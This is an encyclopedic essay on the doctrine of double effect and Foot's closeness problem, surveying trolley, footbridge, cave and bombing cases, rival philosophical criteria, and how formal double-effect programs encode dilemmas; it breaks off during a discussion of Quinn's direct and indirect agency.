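# The closeness problem and how formal double-effect systems decide which effects are intended

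## Double effect, the trolley cases and Foot's objection

In moral philosophy, the doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm, such as a death, as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The doctrine developed in Catholic moral theology, and people have invoked it in debates about wartime bombing, abortion, self-defence and pain relief for the dying. Since about 2015, computer scientists have also written programs that apply it to moral dilemmas.

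Anyone who uses the doctrine has to tell a means from a side effect. The closeness problem is the difficulty of saying when a harm is so closely tied to an intended means that it counts as intended too. The philosopher Philippa Foot raised it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), and no answer has won general acceptance since. For a program to judge a dilemma, a modeller has to write it down as a set of events, facts and causal links, and the choice of what to list separately can determine the verdict before the program starts reasoning.

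### The four conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender intends to save his own life and uses no more violence than that takes. Later writers turned the thought into a checklist. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 requires four things at once:

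1. The act clause: the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The intention clause: the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The means clause: the bad effect does not bring about the good effect.
4. The proportionality condition: there is a sufficiently grave reason for letting the bad effect happen.

The intention clause and the means clause overlap but differ. The means clause concerns the causal order of events, which an outsider could check without asking the agent. The intention clause concerns the agent's plan. By Foot's definition, a person strictly intends both his ends and the means he takes to them, including means he regrets. He intends the effects he merely foresees only "obliquely", a term she took from Jeremy Bentham. An agent who knowingly uses a harm as a means therefore violates both clauses. If he wants the harm for its own sake and it does nothing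 for the good end, he violates only the intention clause.

The doctrine of double effect does not make a foreseen harm acceptable by default. In Foot's example, merchants sell cooking oil that they know is poisonous. The deaths are not part of their plan, but the merchants are still murderers, because earning a living does not justify killing people even as a side effect. Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine absolutely forbid killing an innocent person as a means. A weaker, secular version holds only that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify it as a means.

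### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the argument relies on two imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The case is adapted from Foot's, in which the driver of a runaway tram must choose between a track with five men on it and a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a passer-by at the switch instead of the driver.

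Thomson introduced the footbridge case in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) and described it at more length in her 1985 paper. Writers sometimes attribute it to Foot, as Dennis and Fisher (2024) do in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. An onlooker on a footbridge sees the trolley coming. Only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it, and the only one available is a fat man leaning over the railing. If the onlooker shoves him over, the trolley hits him and stops, he dies, and the five live. Everyone Thomson had asked about the case told her that the shove would be wrong.

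The numbers are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why the two feel so different. Defenders of double effect say the doctrine can. The 2014 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives their reading in its plainest form: whoever throws a man in front of the trolley intends harm to him as a means of saving the five, while whoever diverts the trolley only foresees a death. The doctrine should therefore forbid the push and, if the other conditions hold, allow the switch.

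Foot used two cases to show what it means to need someone's death. If the man on the tram driver's chosen track found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not jump off and kill him with a crowbar. In the other case, a judge plans to frame and execute an innocent man to calm rioters who are holding five hostages. If hanging the man proves difficult, the judge has to make sure he dies some other way. Foot did not think this contrast justified the doctrine, but it gives a rough check on whether a death is part of someone's plan.

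The two verdicts are fairly robust. Simon Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, reports that participants in many studies, across ages and cultures, tend to allow the switch and reject the push, though there is nearly always a minority who would push. Some philosophers reject the switch too, including Thomson, who by 2008 had come to think that a bystander may not turn the trolley.

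### The crushed skull and the man in the cave

Foot did not raise the closeness problem with a trolley. She used a medical case and a caving story.

In the medical case, a woman in labour will die unless a surgeon crushes the skull of her child. Catholics who used the doctrine forbade the operation because they held that the surgeon would directly intend the child's death, but would merely foresee the mother's death if he did not operate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this misapplies the doctrine. The operation saves the mother by letting the child's head pass through the birth canal. The child's death contributes nothing to this, so strictly speaking it is a side effect.

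Foot conceded that the wording of the doctrine allows Hart's reading, but thought that such a reading would "make nonsense of it from the beginning". If crushing the skull and killing the child are one event under two descriptions, a surgeon may want that event under one description and hate it under the other, but there is no second event that he does not aim at. To anyone who insists that there are two events, she replied that they are still "obviously much too close" for the doctrine to distinguish between them.

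Foot used the caving story to show how odd the strict reading is. A fat man leading a party of potholers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the rest if they do nothing. In the other, rescuers will free him in due course. The party might defend using the dynamite by calling his death a merely foreseen consequence of blowing him up. They did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". In a milder version of the plea, they wanted only to get him out of the opening with the dynamite. Foot believed that people who use the doctrine would reject this plea, and would be right to.

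The excuse about blasting him out of the cave is harder to dismiss than the other, because a man can leave a cave mouth alive but can't survive being blown into small pieces. The potholers would be glad if he did survive. Excuses of this kind form a series, each an honest account of what the party needs and each a little further from the death. At some point in the series the excuse stops being absurd, and Foot expected the doctrine's users to have "considerable difficulty" in saying where. She asked what the criterion of "closeness" is if anything very close to a person's aim counts as part of the aim. A usable criterion has to sort harms into intended and unintended without first looking up whether the act was wrong, since otherwise calling a harm "too close" would only restate that the act is forbidden.

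Foot raised the closeness question but put it aside and kept to cases that are clear on any reasonable definition. She gave up the doctrine mainly because she had come to think that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them, and that this explains the cases better. For example, a hospital might be able to save five patients only by making a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth in a nearby room. His death would be a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Later critics gave the closeness question much more weight than she did.

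### Why the footbridge is exposed

The potholers' plea works just as well in the footbridge case. Fitzpatrick applies a definition adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett: an agent intends the expected consequences of an act that explain why she does it, and merely foresees the rest. The pusher therefore intends to put the man on the track, stop the trolley with him and save the five. The man's injuries don't explain the push, and the pusher would be quite happy to see him get up unhurt. Foot's crowbar test gives the same result, because if the trolley stopped and the man survived, the pusher would have no reason to kill him. In this respect the pusher is like the tram driver and unlike the judge.

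As Fitzpatrick observes, the principle that whoever intends an end intends the known means does not help, because the dispute is about what belongs to the means. Thomson counted among an agent's means everything he has to succeed in doing if the trolley is to threaten the one instead of the five. On the footbridge, that includes toppling the man into the trolley's path but not his dying. She also noted that, in applying double effect, some people ask whether the killing is a means and others ask whether the death is. The difference matters because "the killing" may be just another name for the push, which is certainly a means, while the death follows from the push.

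The means clause does not forbid the push either, because the man's heavy body blocks the trolley and would stop it even if he lived. The act clause would forbid the push if the act were described as "killing a man" but might allow it if the act were described as "moving a man", which is the problem of description again.

So the doctrine permits the push, and the same problem arises outside the trolley cases. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, states the general worry that intentions are so fine-grained that in nearly any situation an agent need not intend harm. Bennett supplied the standard illustration using terror bombing, a textbook example of what the doctrine forbids. His bomber attacks civilians to break the enemy's morale, but he can say that he needs them only to seem dead for long enough to have that effect, and that he would be glad if they turned out to be alive. Even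 Foot's judge could try a similar argument, since the rioters need only believe that the culprit has been hanged.

If these pleas succeed, the doctrine forbids almost nothing. It still rules out harm that an agent wants for its own sake. But as the 2014 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry pointed out, nearly everyone already rejects such harm, and ruling it out is not what makes double effect distinctive. All other harms are judged by the proportionality condition alone, under which five lives outweigh one, even though the doctrine was meant to limit this kind of weighing.

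Counting more harms as intended is not enough either. Critics of the doctrine argue that any definition broad enough to condemn the push also condemns the switch. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the same problem in medicine, where the doctrine traditionally allows a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb but forbids an abortion to save her life. It is hard to see why the death of the fetus would be an intended means in the abortion but only a side effect in the removal of the womb.

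Philosophers disagree about how much the closeness problem damages the doctrine. Stuchlik argues that they have exaggerated the problem and that the doctrine needs no criterion of closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, a recent survey of versions of the objection, concludes that the strongest may be a dilemma combining two existing versions, and that this dilemma remains unsolved.

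### Writing the footbridge down for a program

Formal double-effect programs start from an encoding rather than a story in English. The encoding is a formal description of the dilemma that lists its actions, events, facts, causal links and values. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, for example, use events, background axioms about how the world works, and fluents, which are facts that can change over time, such as "the man is alive". Each fluent has a numerical value at each moment. Good effects are fluents with positive values, and bad effects are fluents with negative ones. Dennis and Fisher describe a similar encoding, in which the modeller also states outright which consequences the agent intends by each action. The program needs the encoding before it can apply the doctrine's clauses. The means clause, for instance, becomes a check that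 no item with a negative value causes an item with a positive one.

For the footbridge, a modeller can write the collision down in either of these ways:

- Bundled encoding: push → the trolley stops against the man and kills him → the five live.
- Split encoding: push → the man's body blocks the trolley → the five live; and, on a separate branch, the man's body blocks the trolley → the man dies.

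In the bundled encoding, blocking the trolley and the man's death are a single event, fact or variable. That item has a negative value, because a man dies in it, and it is also what saves the five. The check finds a bad thing causing a good thing and rejects the push. In the split encoding the two are separate, so that either can be removed alone. Blocking the trolley has no negative value of its own. The death has a very large one, but nothing good follows from it, and the check finds no fault. The man, the trolley and the pusher's motives are the same in both encodings. (How closely a given program follows this pattern depends on how it tests for causes and means.)

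Foot's two replies to Hart correspond to the two encodings. If crushing the skull and killing the child are one event, the bundled encoding is correct. If they are two events that are much too close to separate, the split encoding is correct, but the program also needs the criterion Foot asked for, a rule for treating the pair as one.

Dennis and Fisher ran into the difference by accident, in a case where nobody needed to be harmed. They were building a reasoner for a smart home that should evacuate people when a fire breaks out in the dark. Having the lights on carried a value of −1, for the electricity, and people being safe carried +10. People can leave only if the lights are on, because they need to see. Something with a negative value was therefore causing the rescue, which the means clause forbids, so the system did not evacuate anyone. The developers had not expected this and at first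 could not agree on what to do. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence, downstream of the lights being on. This is a split encoding, and it seems plainly right for electricity use, but the same repair permits the push in the footbridge case.

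## When a harm is too close to the means to count as unintended

Foot's first reply to Hart was that crushing the child's skull and killing the child are one event. This suggests that a harm is too close to the means to count as unintended whenever it is the same event as the means. Applying this criterion requires counting events, which philosophers of action do in very different ways.

### One event or several

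Suppose a bystander moves her hand, throws a switch, diverts a trolley and kills a man. For Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, she has performed one act, which can also be described in terms of its effects. Alvin Goldman instead argued in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) that an act is one person's doing one kind of thing at one time. Throwing a switch and killing a man are different kinds of thing, so on his view the bystander performs several acts with a single movement of her hand.

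Neither way of counting gives the verdicts that defenders of double effect want. If diverting the trolley is the same act as killing the man on the side track, and sameness is enough for intention, then the bystander intends to kill him as much as Foot's surgeon intends to kill the child. For this reason, William Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, calls trying to explain closeness by the identity of acts hopeless. On Goldman's count, crushing the skull is never the same act as killing the child, so Hart's reading always succeeds.

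Bennett raised the same problem for events by comparing his terror bomber with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. *Plans and their Accomplishment* (Pruss, 2006) presents the problem as a dilemma about how to count events. If we count them coarsely, the explosion of the tactical bomber's bombs is the same event as the killing of the civilians, so he intends the killing. If we count them very finely, even the terror bomber can say that he intends only "the deaths of the civilians as a means to ending the war", which is a different event from their deaths.

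Appealing to time and place does not settle whether the crushing and the death count as one event or two, either. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki* ("Dangerous Connections"), a Polish survey of the closeness debate, presents Bennett's argument on this point. Someone could separate the crushing from the death by the fraction of a second between them. But the same reasoning would separate the blast from the deaths in ordinary terror bombing, and Bennett thought no defender of the doctrine would take that seriously.

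Whether two events are identical would not settle what a person intends, even if everyone agreed on how to count events, because people intend events under descriptions. In Pruss's example, Marcus wants to help the writer Tully by killing his competitor Cicero, unaware that Cicero and Tully are the same man. Marcus intends Cicero's death but not Tully's, although they are the same death. A person can intend one and not the other even when he knows the two are the same. Chyrowicz relates Alison Hills's example of a pilot who knows that the ball-bearing factory he is bombing is the largest factory in the city, but never concludes that he wants to destroy the largest factory in the city.

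### The bomber who needs only the appearance of death

Bennett's terror bomber, who says he needs the civilians only to seem dead, relies on the same gap between an event and its descriptions. In 1981 Bennett concluded from the case that the idea of intending something as a means has no firm theoretical basis, and he wanted to drop the idea from basic moral thinking. By 1995 he was calling the bomber's conclusion "outright crazy" and using it only against one criterion of closeness.

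Fitzpatrick, Pruss and Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, all give a good answer to the bomber's plea in its original form. The bomber has no holograms or knock-out gas, and he has chosen to make the civilians look dead by killing them. He drops the bombs to kill them, kills them to make them look dead, and makes them look dead to demoralise the enemy. He is therefore relying on their deaths as a means, and is mistaken to think of them as a side effect.

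The bomber might add that he would be just as happy if the shock waves miraculously only knocked everyone out. Fitzpatrick replies that this shows only that the deaths are not his end and that his end could conceivably come about in another way; he has still chosen killing as his means. The same caution applies to Foot's crowbar test, since a person may have no wish to finish off a survivor and still have chosen killing as his means.

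A bomber can instead say that his means is to hit the civilians with bombs hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that their deaths are a further result of the impact. Delaney discusses a case of Mark Johnston's in which the deaths play no part in making the enemy surrender. The enemy's leaders sit in an impregnable fortress and can see only screens that register whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. They will surrender if the screens register detonations.

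The footbridge case has the same structure as Johnston's case, since the man's death plays no part in stopping the trolley. So the answer to Bennett's original bomber is a good one, but it does not apply to the person who pushes the man.

### Harms that are certain to follow

Defining intention only by what the agent knew, without regard to descriptions or causal chains, would erase the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm on which the doctrine rests. Henry Sidgwick recommended in 1874 that "intention" cover every consequence an agent foresees as certain or probable. By that standard, the potholers intend the fat man's death and the pusher intends his victim's. But the bystander at the switch also intends the death of the man on the side track if she is equally certain that the trolley will kill him, and the tactical bomber intends the deaths he foresees.

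Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, objects that Sidgwick's proposal misdescribes intention even where morality is not at stake. A cyclist going for a ride may be certain that it will slightly change the local health service's exercise statistics and that anyone who calls will get no answer, without intending either. The same cyclist may intend to beat a personal best while thinking it very unlikely. So no level of probability, including certainty, separates intended effects from unintended ones.

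Bennett tried to define closeness by relations between states of affairs. Causal necessity, where the means makes the harm inevitable, counts too many harms as intended, as foreseen certainty does. Logical entailment is too strict. A surgeon who intends to crush a child's skull must intend to change its shape, but crushing it does not entail the child's death, because it is logically possible for God to restore the skull afterwards. Fitzpatrick thinks a criterion that misses this case misses a central example of closeness.

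Bennett ended up with a looser test, under which two things are bound together if an ordinary person finds it inconceivable to have one without the other. As Chyrowicz explains it, an ordinary person can imagine medicine good enough to keep a very young fetus alive outside the womb, but not medicine that brings back a man burnt to ashes. Under this test, the surgeon can remove a cancerous womb without intending the fetus's death, but the potholers' excuse fails.

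Critics responded with the example of a weapons store in the basement of a building where civilians live. Anyone can imagine the residents surviving an attack on the building, yet their deaths seem very close to its destruction. People also differ in what they find inconceivable. The footbridge case is a problem for Bennett too, because a man is unlikely to survive being hit by a trolley, but it is easy to imagine that he does.

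### Causing a death and constituting one

Fitzpatrick himself proposes that a harm is too close to the means when the intended state of affairs constitutes the harm, and not when it merely causes it, however certain the harm may be. The dynamite causes both the potholer's being in pieces and his death, but his being in pieces constitutes his death rather than causing it. Fitzpatrick compares the potholers' excuse to claiming to aim at a spot on a target but not at the target.

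In the switch case, by contrast, the trolley's change of track causes a death some distance away and some time later. Because the relation is causal, the bystander can intend the change of track without intending the death, even if she is certain that it will follow. Fitzpatrick can also agree with Anscombe and Davidson that diverting the trolley and killing the man are one act, since his criterion compares states of affairs and not acts.

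He adds two restrictions. The agent must know about the connection, and the connection must be natural. If a university rule makes any student with an F ineligible for financial aid, the grade constitutes the ineligibility, but a teacher who dislikes the rule can give a deserved F without intending the student to lose the aid, because other people made the rule. The potholers have no such defense, because the connection between a man's being in pieces and his being dead doesn't depend on a rule anyone made.

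Several harder cases come out in plausible ways:

- A woman cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, knowing that he will bleed to death. If she cuts him on Monday and he dies on Tuesday, the cut causes the death without constituting it, so she need not intend the death.
- A surgeon removes a cancerous womb and the fetus dies almost immediately. The removal and the death happen to different objects, so this is also causation.
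- A bomber destroys a whole area to kill one militant in it. Fitzpatrick holds that destroying the area constitutes destroying the people there, much as erasing a computer file erases the text in it. The bomber therefore cannot call the civilian deaths unintended, although he does not use the civilians as the terror bomber does.

The main weakness is that Fitzpatrick explains constitution with examples and doesn't define it. He thinks a strict definition would impose false precision, and that grey areas no more undermine the distinction here than dusk undermines the one between day and night. Douglas and Zohny object in *The Negative Effects of Neurointerventions* that he explains the distinction between intended and foreseen effects with another that is unexplained and no clearer. In the area-bombing case, they say, it is just as natural to hold that destroying the occupants partly constitutes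 destroying the area, which reverses the relation. They credit Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless with the further point that constitution may not be able to run in both directions.

Chyrowicz doubts the verdict about the womb. She thinks that removing a womb with a fetus inside that cannot live anywhere else may well constitute a death, even though removing a womb does not in general constitute one. Whether the connection is causal or constitutive then depends on how much of the situation the description of the means includes, which is the original difficulty.

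In the footbridge case, if the trolley kills the man at once, being crushed plausibly constitutes his death, so the pusher intends his death. If he dies in hospital the next day, the collision and the death look as distinct as the cut on Monday and the death on Tuesday. It would be strange if the wrongness of the push depended on how long the man takes to die. A defender could say instead that the pusher intends a serious injury, since being hit by a trolley constitutes being badly hurt whenever death comes. But the defender would then have to hold that the doctrine forbids seriously injuring one person to save five, and explain why the woman may cut her attacker.

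### What a successful plan accomplishes

Pruss thinks it is a mistake to look for closeness within intention. In his example, an eccentric but always truthful magnate will give billions to famine relief, saving a million lives, if you sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. You shoot him and say in court that you intended to kill a mammal. Pruss accepts that this is an accurate report of your intention, because the victim's humanity explains nothing about why you fired, but it is worthless as a defence.

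He therefore replaces intention with accomplishment. An agent's plan determines what would count as carrying it out, and whatever does carry it out is an accomplishment under every true description. The death of the first mammal was the death of the zookeeper, so you accomplished the zookeeper's death. Likewise, if an executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and the subordinate wins it by bombing a competitor's offices, the executive accomplishes the bombing even if she never expected one.

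Pruss's revised principle covers "basic evils", which are things bad in themselves, such as a death. Under this principle, an action is intrinsically wrong on account of a basic evil if and only if it accomplishes that evil. Pruss avoids Bennett's dilemma about bombing by holding that a cause is always distinct from its effect. The tactical bomber accomplishes the explosion, which causes the deaths and so cannot be identical with them. The explosion is bad only because of what it leads to, so it is not a basic evil.

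Unfortunately, this reasoning also applies to the pusher. He plans for the man's body to absorb the trolley's kinetic energy. Because that absorption causes the death, it is distinct from the death, so the pusher has accomplished no basic evil. Pruss concedes this and adds a separate principle, that it is typically wrong to accomplish the grave danger of an innocent person who has not consented to it. The pusher does this because absorbing the energy is itself the danger, whereas the bystander at the switch accomplishes only the trolley's taking a certain track, which is dangerous only because someone happens to be standing there.

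Ralph Wedgwood's solution, as Chyrowicz describes it, also bases the objection on the collision rather than the death. He asks how a decent person with true general expectations would react to learning that a state of affairs had come about. News that a trolley has hit a man is bad even before anyone learns whether he died, and things then turn out as badly as one would expect. News that a trolley has moved to a side track is not bad, so the bystander does not intend a bad state of affairs, whereas the pusher does.

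This gives the usual verdicts, and in the split encoding it would mean giving the blocking of the trolley its own negative value. But critics of Wedgwood point out that the second piece of news sounds much worse if it mentions the workman stuck on the side track. Pruss faces the same question, since the trolley's new path is harmless only under a description that leaves the man out. Leaving him out may be justifiable because his presence is no use to the bystander, but that justification relies on her plan, not on the news or the danger. Pruss leaves open how to individuate accomplishments, and is confident only that individuating them as finely as propositions would justify almost everything.

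### What any competent observer would say

Chappell regards the metaphysics of closeness as a distraction. On this view, intentions are normally public, and other people can often see what someone intends more clearly than he can. A person who knowingly fires a loaded gun at someone's head intends to kill, whatever he tells himself. Chappell takes the idea partly from Anscombe, who wrote that the circumstances "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit" and ridiculed the excuse of a man who says he is only moving a knife through a region of space occupied by a human neck.

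For Chappell, a shared repertoire of recognisable actions determines what a person has done, just as the conventions of English determine what a speaker's chosen sounds mean. By this standard, cutting off a baby's head counts as killing it. Chappell also insists that an act can have several intentions at once, so someone who uses a miner's body to block a trolley and intends to injure him may also intend to kill him.

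Chappell's counterexample to measuring closeness is a time capsule. The people who bury it intend to put a tin in the ground and to tell the people of 2350 about life in 2011. They also know that they are giving looters in the twenty-second century something they might steal, but they do not intend this, even though it falls between the other two in time. No cut-off on a scale of distance could include the near and far descriptions but exclude the middle one.

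An appeal to competent observers is least useful where they disagree. Chappell says that the bystander who diverts the trolley does not kill the man on the side track, whereas someone who cuts up a tramp for transplant organs does kill him. Plenty of fluent speakers would say that the bystander kills too. Disapproval may also affect these descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Joshua Knobe's finding that people are readier to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If so, the shared repertoire may contain the moral verdict that the doctrine was supposed to provide.

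Delaney sees this danger and uses the term "backsolving" for the practice of deciding which acts are wrong and then sorting their effects into intended and foreseen to match. He wants a notion of intention that is independent of morality but still blocks excuses like those of Johnston's bombers. He suggests that some effects have a "felt closeness" that prevents a clean separation. In one version of this idea, the attackers have a single complex intention, to detonate the weapons and kill the civilians. In the other, they have two intentions, and a rational person can't have the first without the second. The second version implies that the attackers intend the deaths as an end, because the deaths are no use to them as a means. Delaney accepts this odd result.

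Delaney's clearest case is a variant of the cave case. Two safe-crackers are suffocating in a vault because a fat man is blocking the airway, and they decide to dismember him. Delaney says that they intend to kill him, and it is hard to disagree. But his account doesn't settle cases where people's sense of closeness differs. He admits that nobody has turned felt closeness into a precise standard, which is why he gives closeness only two cheers in his title.

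### The strict view

The Catholic thinkers John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle accept the result that the other accounts try to avoid. They hold that a person intends only her end and her chosen means, and accepts everything else as a side effect, however close and certain it is. Grisez applied this to the skull-crushing operation and, like Hart, concluded that the surgeon intends only to alter the skull. On this view, many deaths that earlier Catholic writers called direct killings are unintended.

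Lawrence Masek defends a similar definition, which Chyrowicz sets out. On his definition, an agent intends an effect only if she seeks it for its own sake or believes it belongs to the causal chain that makes the action worth doing. He supports this with everyday cases in which people work against an effect they knowingly produce. Loggers wear ear protection against the noise of their own saws, and someone who switches on a reading lamp may turn up the air conditioning to cancel its heat. It would be strange to say that they intend the noise or the heat, even though they know these are inseparable from what they do.

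The strict view looks most attractive in cases of self-defence. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person whose only protection against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at the attacker from close range. Followers of Aquinas accept that the defender can intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while foreseeing that the flames will kill him. A theory that connects being burned with dying as closely as Fitzpatrick connects being blown up with dying would need another reason to permit the defender to fire.

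The strict view still forbids some killings done for good ends. When a blackmailer will spare his hostages only if someone kills a particular man, the person who complies needs the man dead, so the death is not a side effect. Finnis makes this point himself. But the potholers, Johnston's bombers and the footbridge pusher do not need anyone dead, so the intention clause no longer forbids what they do.

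Chappell thinks this destroys the absolute prohibitions that the view's defenders care about. An abortion doctor can say she is only clearing an obstacle, and a concentration camp guard can say he is only mixing chemicals to keep his job. The guard is a poor example because his job is to kill people and he keeps it by killing them, like the man who obeys the blackmailer. The abortion example is much harder to answer because it has the same form as Grisez's own account of the skull-crushing operation.

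A defender can reply that an unintended killing may be wrong for other reasons. Pruss credits Mark Murphy with the suggestion that many closeness cases are about justice and authority: it is admirable to throw yourself on a grenade but wrong to throw a bystander on it. That may well be right about the footbridge. But then double effect no longer explains why the footbridge differs from the switch, and explaining this was a large part of the doctrine's appeal.

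### Whether the doctrine needs a criterion at all

In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Nelkin and Rickless examined the main proposals and concluded that they all fall short. Some of their objections concern accounts based on how an intention works in a person's planning. Michael Bratman had argued that a terror bomber who intends to kill children will choose his weapons for that purpose, reject other operations that would lead to the children's evacuation, and change course if they move to another school. The tactical bomber does none of this. The test separates the two bombers well, but it also implies that the potholers don't intend the man's death, since they choose where to place the dynamite in order to clear the exit and would call for help if he survived.

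Hills tried to show that the potholers intend the man's death by asking what else they probably intend. If he survived the blast, he would be in a terrible state, perhaps worse than death. Decent people would want to spare him that, so they would probably make sure that the explosion killed him, and in that case they intend to kill him. Chyrowicz reports that Nelkin and Rickless apply the same reasoning to the skull-crushing operation and reach the paradoxical result that the less callous the surgeon is, the more interested she ought to be in killing the child.

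T. A. Cavanaugh extended Bratman's approach and avoided the word "killing". In his account, the surgeon selects her instruments and directs her movements in order to crush the child's skull, so she intends a grave physical harm, which Cavanaugh thinks is enough to forbid the operation. A surgeon who removes a cancerous womb does not plan how to harm the fetus, and her operation would succeed even if the fetus lived. Nelkin and Rickless object that Cavanaugh describes the intention to crush the skull in detail but doesn't explain why the surgeon can't have that intention without also intending to kill. The objection is correct, but it is weaker against someone who thinks that intending grave harm is wrong even without an intention to kill. Cavanaugh would still need to explain why crushing a skull is itself a harm and not just a cause of one.

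Philosophers have responded to these failures in different ways. Warren Quinn had already proposed revising the doctrine so that it no longer depends on whether the harm itself is intended. Chyrowicz suspects that the standard cases differ too much in structure for one principle to cover them, and suggests judging at least some of them individually, as Aquinas did with self-defence. Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) replies to Nelkin and Rickless and, according to Chyrowicz, defends Cavanaugh's position.

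In his later book, *Intention and Wrongdoing*, Stuchlik faces what many consider the hardest form of the problem, because he holds an Anscombean account of intentional action on which intentions are very fine-grained. According to John Schwenkler's review, critics argue that Stuchlik must either widen intention to include whatever is close to the agent's plan or admit that intention matters less to morality than he claimed. Stuchlik rejects both options, arguing that fine-grained intentions are defensible and do not excuse Bennett's bomber. He uses a range of real and imagined cases to argue that serious moral thinking does depend on such a fine distinction between intended and incidental harm. The book persuaded Schwenkler, who used to consider closeness an extremely serious challenge to the doctrine, that the problem is probably spurious.

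Harrison Lee disagrees in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, which the *Journal of Value Inquiry* listed as forthcoming in 2025. He holds that his dilemma still has no solution, and he complains that philosophers have stated the objection in several ways without paying enough attention to the differences. The complaint seems fair. The reply that the terror bomber makes people look dead by killing them answers Bennett well, but it gives no reason to say that the man on the footbridge stops the trolley by dying.

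## Forbidding the harmful use of a person instead of intended harm

Warren Quinn accepted Hart and Bennett's narrow view of intention, under which a terror bomber or a footbridge pusher might not intend to harm anyone. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) instead changes what the doctrine forbids. In Quinn's version, a choice is suspect whenever the agent intends to affect someone and the effect brings harm, even if the agent does not intend the harm.

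### Direct and indirect agency

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote and criticise Quinn's definition. In harmful direct agency, an agent deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved", and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In harmful indirect agency, the agent either intends no such involvement for the victims or intends an involvement that does not contribute to their harm. The harm itself need not be useful to the agent, and what he intends need not be especially close to it.

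The standard cases come out as follows:

- Footbridge: the pusher deliberately puts the man in the trolley's path. The plan works because his body is there to stop the trolley, and the collision harms him. This is direct agency even if the pusher wishes him no harm.
- Cave: the potholers deliberately blast the fat man out of the opening. Clearing him out of the way frees them, and the blast harms him. It makes no difference whether they say they wanted him in small pieces or only out of the cave, because both excuses admit to blasting him.
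- Terror bomber: even if he needs the civilians only to look dead, the explosions serve his plan by hitting them, and also kill them, so this is direct agency too.
- Switch: the bystander wants the trolley off the main track. She has no use for the man on the side track, and her plan would work just as well if he were not there. This is indirect agency.

Simon Fitzpatrick reduces the distinction to a counterfactual question: in the circumstances, did the agent need the victim's involvement to reach the goal? The question requires some care in the cave case. If the fat man had never joined the party, the others would have walked out, so imagining him away makes him look unnecessary to the plan. We have to keep him stuck in the opening and ask whether the party needed to blast him. The same goes for the surgeon who crushes a child's skull. (Some programs apply a similar test by deleting the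 victim from the model.)

Quinn also applied the distinction to cases where doctors leave patients untreated. In one example, doctors who lack the resources to treat everyone with a dangerous disease choose the patients they can cure most easily. In another, doctors deliberately leave the stubborn cases untreated to learn how the disease develops. Only the second group uses the patients it doesn't treat.

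Quinn's principle requires a stronger justification for harmful direct agency than for equally harmful indirect agency, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify a push. He gives a loosely Kantian reason for the difference, which is that someone who harms by direct agency presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. In his later *Reply to Boyle's "Who is entitled to Double Effect?"*, he said the extra wrong lies in subordinating a victim to purposes that the victim rightfully rejects or "cannot rightfully accept".

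Quinn chose the word "involve" over "affect" because of a case he attributed to David Lewis. Enemy leaders are watching a city from a distance and will believe it has been destroyed when they see bombs explode over it. The explosion comes an instant before anyone on the ground feels it, so the bomber doesn't need to physically affect the civilians to achieve his aim. Quinn replied that the bomber still intends to explode bombs over the civilians, which is a way of involving them.

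That reply seems strained. If the civilians had secretly left, the same flash would have convinced the leaders, so the bomber did not need them, judging by Fitzpatrick's question. "Involve" must be broad enough to cover this bomber but narrow enough to exclude the bystander at the switch, who sends a trolley towards a man.

### Cases that come out backwards

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition misclassifies agents even in cases that don't depend on how the intended effect is described. In their example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library to ask her out. He gets Sam to leave with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing in the area and that one of them will kill Sam. Quinn's definition counts this as direct agency because Sam's departure serves Jack's plan and leads to Sam's death. But the death is of no use to Jack,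 who in that respect resembles the tactical bomber.

Bill, on the other hand, wants Sam dead. He drives to the coffeehouse car park to run Sam over in case the drunk drivers miss him. Sam notices Bill's flashy car, swerves onto a railway line and is killed by a train. Bill intended to hit Sam with his car. That never happened, so what he intended for Sam did not contribute to the death. Bill's agency is indirect on Quinn's definition, and the doctrine treats Jack more severely than Bill.

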